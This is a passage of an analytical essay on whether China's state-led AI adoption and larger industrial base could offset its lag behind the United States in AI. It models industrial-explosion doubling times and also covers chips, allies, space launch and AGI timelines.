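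Mobile payments spread faster in China than almost anywhere, and more than a billion people there now pay by phone. Few Chinese had credit cards, and a shopkeeper needed only a printed code to accept payments. But private companies, Alibaba and Tencent, drove most of this growth while regulators largely left them alone. The state's own digital currency was used much less at first. By August 2022, after more than two years of trials, people had spent a total of about 100 billion yuan with it, less than the private apps handle in a day.

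Electric cars are a better example of what the state can do, because subsidies and rules clearly helped China get ahead. But a driver who buys one doesn't have to reorganise anything. Ding's theory is about technologies that thousands of different businesses must each fit into their own work, and neither example involves that kind of technology.

In AI, the deficit no longer seems to exist for individuals, but the evidence for firms is mixed. China's cloud use is less than half the American level, but its factories install about five times as many robots per dollar of output, so Chinese manufacturers can adopt new technology quickly when it suits them. Ding's measure of universities is out of date, since more authors at the largest AI conference now work in China than in the United States. His claim still looks plausible for offices and small firms, but much less plausible for large factories.

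### What the state does well

The government can change rules quickly. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, notes in the DigiChina collection that by March 2026 robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities but could operate commercially in only six American ones. The number of cities is a weak measure of success, because a city may have only a few dozen cars. But driverless cars can't start until a government allows them on the road, and Chinese officials set up trial zones and wrote rules for liability and insurance as they went.

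Public money can also help when hospitals or mines are waiting for others to try a new system first. The first user pays for the mistakes, and later users learn from them for free. A subsidy, a cheap loan or an order to a state company can persuade one to go first. The State Council also told officials to allow for trial and error, which matters because a failed project can end a manager's career.

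### What the state does badly

The same pressure leads to duplication. Chongqing alone wants 14 of its districts and development zones to build up an embodied AI industry and 12 to do the same in smart cars, and other provinces have similar plans. Beijing is aware of the danger and tells officials in the Five-Year Plan to avoid "low-efficiency or ineffective investment", but local governments were just as eager to build carmakers.

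Targets also encourage people to report success. The economists Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu studied an earlier Chinese tax cut for companies that spent enough on research. They estimated in 2021 that about a quarter of the increase in reported research spending was other expenses relabeled as research. If AI Plus had a similar effect, about three-quarters of the reported growth in AI use would still be real. But the overstated share could be larger, because a company can claim to use AI more easily than it can relabel expenses as research, particularly when nobody has defined what counts as using AI.

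Political control also hinders AI developers and users. Only two of the 13 targets in Chongqing's plan are binding, and both concern content. Illegal information may make up no more than 5% of training data, and at least 90% of what models produce must pass inspection. Chinese law treats a lot of political speech as illegal, so developers have to spend time and compute on filtering. Companies in China also can't openly use the best American models, because the Chinese government hasn't approved them and their developers don't offer them there.

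The preference for domestic chips also leaves users with slower or less convenient tools for now. Sun asks whether the technical choices built into China's subsidies are sound, and what will happen if they aren't. Ding similarly warns that a government that sets standards early is what the economist Paul David called a "blind giant", which knows too little about the technology and may commit everyone to an outdated version.

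State mobilisation therefore works well in mines, ports and power grids, where the state owns the companies using AI, sites are similar and results are easy to measure in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. It helps much less in private offices, where employees have to work out for themselves what AI is good for. American firms have an advantage in office work because they have better models and use the cloud much more widely. Such work also makes up a larger share of America's economy than of China's.

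### Whether AI will need help to spread

How much AI Plus matters also depends on what slows adoption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

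The electrification of factories is the classic example of slow organisational change. In early factories, one large steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor, kept the shafts and gained little. Productivity rose strongly only in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations, when firms gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt their factories around the flow of work.

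If AI follows this pattern, China has time to make up for its weaker models, and its government might gain years by getting firms to start early. But Beijing can more easily get a company to buy AI tools than to reorganize its work around them. A manager who has to report that the company uses AI can install a chatbot in a week without changing how the company works.

The opposing view is that very capable AI would not need such help. An AI agent as able as a good employee could read a company's documents, learn its software and ask questions when unsure, so the company could give it work much as it would a new recruit. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to reorganise around electricity, but an AI agent could plan the reorganisation itself. Competition would push firms to adopt it, because those that refused would have much higher costs.

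There is some evidence for this in software, where AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. But programmers can test code immediately, their work is already digital, and AI companies understand their own product unusually well. A hospital has none of these advantages, and it also has to deal with patients and regulators and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

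Both views could be right about different kinds of work. Agents may spread through software, finance and design within a few years but take decades to change hospitals and building sites. AI Plus would then help China most in the slower industries, where there is time for trials, training and new rules. In the faster ones, companies in both countries would adopt agents about as quickly as they could get the chips to run them. The state could do little to speed this up except help pay for compute.

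## How much a larger industrial base could make up for a late start

An industrial explosion, in which AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots, would let industry grow without waiting for new workers. Such an explosion has never happened and may never happen, but China's factories would matter more in one than in any other scenario. A country that got the necessary AI late might still end up ahead if it had enough factories when it started. The longest delay it could make up depends mostly on how fast industry would then grow.

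### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who work at the research group Forethought, divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

In the first stage, AI helps human workers produce more. A worker might wear a phone so that an AI system could watch the work and give advice. AI could also replan whole factories and coordinate building projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three possible gains. More productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together these would raise output 12 times, which they round to about ten.

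Tenfold looks too high, because workers who produce twice as much also need twice as much steel and electricity, and good firms do better than average ones partly by having better machines. This stage would suit China in one respect, since it has far more factory workers and a lot of idle machinery. But advising every worker takes compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China has about two million H100-equivalents, or one for every 60 people in manufacturing. The United States has about 14 million, more than one for each of its factory workers.

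In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers, including those who make robots. Output can then double repeatedly, and the important number is how long each doubling takes. One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of this time is based on American factories, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of machines and buildings (their note misprints both figures as billions). At that rate, the factories would need about two years to produce as much capital as they use. Running them all night and managing them better could cut this to a year or less.

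Davidson and Hadshar base their other estimate on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. It would take longer if the robots also had to build the factories that make them, so this estimate is also about a year.

The paper's estimate is more tentative than this sounds, because its appendix ends by suggesting "a few years". A doubling time of a few years seems more likely at first. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled only about every two years when demand was strong.

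Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by learning curves in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. In the third stage, microscopic machines would copy themselves in days or weeks. The evidence for this comes mostly from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Nobody knows how to build such machines, so the calculations below mostly concern the second stage.

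### Binder's calculation from 402 industries

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate. Damon Binder is a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. He argues that such AI could also control robots, and assumes no other new technology.

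Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to correctly forecast US steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one holds.

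Binder replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy can make for itself. He then looks for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if they put all their output back into growth, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. With only one industry, the calculation would be simple:

growth rate = (output − materials − replacement of worn-out capital) ÷ capital

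As a made-up example, suppose machines and buildings worth $100 produce $150 of goods a year. If $70 pays for materials and power and $10 replaces worn-out equipment, $70 is left to build more. Capital then grows at a rate of 70% a year and doubles in about 12 months. With 402 industries, the industries also have to expand in the right proportions, because a new steelworks is useless without more ore and electricity.

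Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. Data for other rich countries give similar results. The growth rate barely changes if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they make up only a small part of total output. If the economy consumed half its output, it would double every 20 months. If it gave up fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

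Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. Investing more would do little to speed growth, since there would be nobody to work in the new factories.

These speeds apply only once the economy is automated, and growth would be slower during the transition. Binder modelled the transition with a simpler table of 71 sectors and found that total output would take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. On that schedule, the United States would need about four and a half years to generate as much electricity as China did in 2025. Generation would grow slowly because the power industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. Robot production starts from almost nothing, so a small share of the economy's machinery could double it quickly.

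The weakest assumption is that the robots work. Binder's example is a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour and runs day and night, so it pays for itself in six weeks. UBTech's factory robots sell for about $94,000. At half a person's speed, one would take almost nine months to pay for itself at the same wage, even if it never stopped. Better AI and mass production could close that gap, but Binder's tables can't show whether they will. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made the fair criticism that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but "very little about its likelihood".

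### What a larger base is worth in months

Suppose the United States gets the necessary AI first, and industry in both countries then grows with the same doubling time, T. China starts later, but its industrial base is R times as large. The two countries end up level if China's delay is:

delay = T × log₂(R)

The logarithm gives the number of times American industry must double to match China's. This calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that Chinese industry doesn't grow until it has the AI, and that the two countries don't trade.

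| Measure of the industrial base | R (China ÷ US) | Delay offset if T = 3 months | If T = 1 year | If T = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added in nine advanced industries | 1.5 | 1.8 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Value added in all manufacturing | 1.8 | 2.5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| Electricity generated | 2.4 | 3.8 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| Factory robots in use | 5.1 | 7 months | 28 months | 56 months |
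| Factory robots installed in 2025 | 9.2 | 10 months | 38 months | 77 months |

The robot rows greatly overstate China's advantage. Today's factory robots mostly repeat fixed movements and are a small part of any country's industrial equipment. An industrial explosion would also have to double the number of steelworks, machine-tool makers, chemical plants and power stations. Manufacturing value added covers most of these, so 1.8 is the most defensible figure. It is probably a little low, because Chinese goods are cheap, so the same dollar value represents more physical output. A ratio of 1.8 to 2.4 seems reasonable and would offset a delay of 10 to 15 months if output doubled every year.

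If China's industrial base is 1.8 times as large as that of the United States (R = 1.8) and output doubles every year, a seven-month delay, the average lag of Chinese AI models, would leave China with 1.2 times as much industrial output as the United States. A 14-month delay, the longest lag Epoch AI has measured, would leave it with only 0.8 times as much. Binder points out that a two-year head start means four times the production. Even with China's larger base, that would leave the United States with 2.2 times China's output.

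The shorter the doubling time T, the shorter the delay that China's larger industrial base could make up for. If the first doubling took three years, as it might during Binder's transition, China could start two and a half years late and still match American output. If industry doubled every three months, a seven-month delay would leave China with little more than a third of American output.

### How chips and allies change the answer

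China would also need enough chips to run the AI. One way to allow for this is to treat industrial output as depending on both factories and compute:

effective R = (ratio of factories)¹⁻ˢ × (ratio of compute)ˢ

Here s is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. China has 1.8 times the factories and a seventh of the compute. If s is 0.1, its effective advantage falls from 1.8 to 1.4. When output doubles every year, that is worth less than six months, so it would no longer make up for a seven-month lag. If s is above about 0.23, China has no advantage.

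Nobody has measured s for an automated economy. Binder finds that even very expensive chips hardly slow growth, which suggests that s could be small. But his result assumes that the economy can make as many chips as it is willing to pay for, and China can't. Binder expects an industrial explosion to produce tens of millions of robots within a few years. If each needed a quarter of an H100, all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 could run about 3.5 million of them, while Nvidia's could run more than 90 million.

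A chip shortage that slowed China's growth would do more damage than one that only reduced its starting point. Suppose China started seven months after the United States but with 1.8 times as many factories, giving it a 20% lead in output. If China's output then doubled every 15 months while US output doubled every 12, the United States would overtake it in about 16 months.

America's allies matter at least as much as chips. Japan, Germany and South Korea make roughly 15% of the world's manufactured goods. Adding America's 16% brings the total slightly above China's 29%, so R falls to just under one and China's base no longer makes up for any delay. Counting other countries also shrinks China's lead in robots, but doesn't eliminate it. All countries outside China installed about 246,000 robots in 2025, which lowers China's ratio from 9.2 against America alone to 1.4.

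This comparison assumes the allies would get American AI quickly and act as one economy with the United States. The allies might prefer to keep trading with both sides, and China would have partners of its own. But the case for China clearly depends on comparing it with the United States alone.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

If growth stays at a constant rate, the ratio between the two countries stops changing once both have started. Davidson considers what would happen if growth kept accelerating in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). More output would pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output and better technology, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. He illustrates this with the equation:

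Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. If the United States took a year to double its output for the first time, a Chinese base 1.8 times as large would make up for a delay of just under 11 months. That is nearly the same delay as with constant growth, but the consequences of a shorter or longer one are far more extreme. China would pull further and further ahead if it started seven months late, but fall further and further behind if it started 14 months late.

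Under this equation, no industrial base, however large, could make up for a delay of more than two years, because by then American output would be infinite. In reality, limits on energy, land and materials would slow growth long before that.

Trade is the first of four objections Davidson considers. Countries that trade grow more like a single economy. If the United States had 25% of world output and refused to trade, the countries with the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already have that much. Davidson thinks the United States could also pass half alone, because Britain's share of the world economy grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He thinks China might pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial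 build-out.

No country is self-sufficient. If the United States were cut off from the Dutch company ASML, it would have to rediscover how to make the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson thinks cutting off trade might reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level for a while. A country might accept that, he thinks, if its economy would soon be doubling at least once a year. Alternatively, he thinks it could withdraw from trade gradually.

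Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. A leader has to invent new technology, while others can take apart its robots, learn from its published results or train on its models' outputs. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. An American AI company could earn a great deal by directing workers in German factories, but the robots they built would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales.

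Finally, members of a winning bloc might fear that some of them would later do the same to the others. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. That effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls to shut out authoritarian countries. Copying is therefore China's main protection against falling permanently behind. China has so far been good at copying AI models and electric cars, but not the machines that make advanced chips, which it would need most.

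### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. If so, such a state could lose the race to AGI and still become the dominant industrial power.

One possible advantage is in planning. According to a listener's comment on Forethought's page for the episode, MacAskill said superintelligence would make it easier to pass information around a large economy, especially if all the AIs were "working for the same boss". Central planners have lacked the information that market prices provide. The listener objected that prices also reveal what people want. An AI planner could more easily calculate how much wood a table needs than how much someone would give up to have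 it. This objection is weaker for an economy that mainly builds machines for its own factories, but it would matter again once people wanted to consume what the economy produced.

China's higher investment rate is probably a bigger advantage than its larger industrial base. China invests about 40% of its GDP, and the United States a little over 20%. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the United States reinvested half the output of its automated economy and doubled that output every 20 months, while China reinvested everything and doubled its output every 12 months. If China started three years late with 1.8 times the factories, American output would be almost twice China's when China started. China would catch up less than two and a half years later.

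Beijing can also override local opposition to factories and power plants more easily than Washington can. American data centres already face hundreds of local moratoria, and an industrial explosion would need far more land and construction than data centres do.

Binder doubts that a democracy would limit its investment for long, because he expects governments and companies to reinvest most of their output for fear of falling behind others that do. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another. The United States also raised its investment very quickly in the Second World War. High investment can also be inefficient, as China's idle data centres and car factories show. Any advantage from authoritarian rule is therefore most plausible in the first few years, before the United States has fully reacted.

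### Whether a six-month lead would be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded AI Futures Project, thinks a six-month lead in AI could matter more than a much larger industrial base. He expects AI to speed up research enormously once it can do research itself. If progress were 100 times as fast as normal, six months would bring 50 years' worth of new technology. Engineers elsewhere might take months to copy a product, and by then it would be obsolete. The leader could also sell software and drugs to pay for materials and machines from the rest of the world. On this view, even a small country could outgrow much larger ones.

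Davidson has replied that other countries would have capable AI too, so they could also copy faster. He thinks progress in software may slow after an initial burst, which would let others catch up while most of the industrial growth was still to come. The leader would also need help from companies such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the gains or wait and work with a rival.

The two mainly disagree about how fast machines could build more machines soon after AI took over research. If physical capital doubled every three months, American industry would quadruple during a six-month lead and easily overtake China's larger base. If it doubled once a year, American industry would grow by only about 40% in that time, and China would stay ahead. Kokotajlo thinks there is a real chance that superintelligent AI would invent entirely new ways to make things within months, perhaps using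 microscopic machines. There is no direct evidence for such speeds, and factories today usually take one to two years to build.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, doubts that intelligence alone would matter so much. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines gave people much more power, but people also needed mines, railways and factories to use it. If that comparison holds, shortages of physical equipment would limit the value of a lead in software, and China has more of that equipment.

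### American dominance in space launch

Space is one area of heavy industry where the United States is far ahead. Behind the Black, a blog on spaceflight, reports that SpaceX made 168 launches in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and carried over 70% of everything that reached orbit. In November 2026 Davidson and Parrack discussed whether this lead could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, according to Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*. They think SpaceX might give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its giant Starship rocket is flying.

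In the long run, space could matter more than anything on Earth, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the planet. A country that controlled most of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson is unsure whether a country could seize much more than its share of the world economy, since other countries would see the danger and try to stop it.

Space industry would add very little to industrial output at first, because rockets can carry so little. If Starship flew 1,000 times a year with 100 tonnes each time, it would carry 100,000 tonnes. China makes about a billion tonnes of steel a year, 10,000 times as much. Space industry would become important only once machines in space could build more machines from materials found there.

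The military effects could come much sooner. America's Golden Dome missile-defence project includes plans for interceptors in orbit, and a country with nearly all the launch capacity could try to keep rivals out of space. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do this but refrain from using it. Rivals could also respond by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with lasers or attacking launch sites.

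China is trying to catch up in space launch. A speaker at the Aspen Security Forum's *Out of This World* session said it was building large factories and new launch sites, and asked whether its space industry would develop as its electric vehicle industry had. China has also made progress in recovering boosters, a step towards the reusable rockets that made SpaceX's launches cheap. But rockets have more in common with airliners than with cars, so China may need longer to catch up than it did in electric cars.

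### Why many economists expect no explosion

Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. Binder complains that they usually avoid the question by assuming that AI will stay much less capable. For example, a Nobel laureate's well-known estimate that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years assumes, he says, that AI stays at roughly its 2023 abilities.

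A more serious reason for doubt is that the tasks people still had to do would limit the pace, as in AI research. Binder replies that workers could move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. But a shortage of people with the right skills would probably slow growth much earlier. Such a limit would be less of a problem for China, which has more workers to move.

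Weak demand could also slow growth, and Chinese carmakers already build more than they can sell at a profit. In Binder's economy, factories would mostly sell to other factories, so consumers would matter less at first. But someone would have to finance years of construction before those factories produced much that people wanted. Private investors might hesitate to do that, though state banks might be willing.

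If the sceptics are right, the delay hardly matters. Countries have typically doubled their output about every 30 years. At that speed, starting seven months late would leave China's output a little over 1% lower than it would otherwise have been. China would keep its lead in manufacturing, but that lead would matter about as much as it does today and would not bring the sudden dominance that makes an industrial explosion so important.

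### Why the date matters

AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) limits these tasks to cognitive ones, so the forecast doesn't imply that robots will be ready by then.

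Others expect AGI to take much longer. Besiroglu and his colleague Ege Erdil told Patel that it was about three decades away. Binder says nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

If advanced AI arrived in 2027 or 2028, it would come at a bad time for China's chip industry. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 100 times as much compute as Huawei in 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory. China's lag in AI could also grow just when it mattered most. Suppose an American lab took six months to get from AI that replaces researchers to AI that beats experts at everything. Parrack estimates that an American lab's edge in compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, so a Chinese lab would need more than 11 months for the same step. A seven-month lag would then grow to more than 12 months, which is too long for an industrial base 1.8 times as large to offset if output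 doubles every year. Copying could shorten the lag again, unless American labs kept their best models to themselves.

If AGI came in the mid-2030s, the extra time would help China mainly by easing its chip shortage, since it would probably have many more chips of its own. Its industrial base would matter only slightly more than it does now. If China and the United States kept adding electricity at their 2025 pace for ten years, China would go from generating 2.4 times as much as the United States to about 2.7 times. At a one-year doubling time, that increase would make up for about two more months of a late start.

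China could benefit if AGI arrived early, before good robots did, because neither country could then start an industrial explosion right away. China might have equally capable AI by the time the robots were ready, so its seven-month lag would no longer delay it. Whichever country could first build millions of reliable robots would then have a head start. China has cheaper parts and more manufacturers, but the United States would have had longer to use its AI to design better robots.
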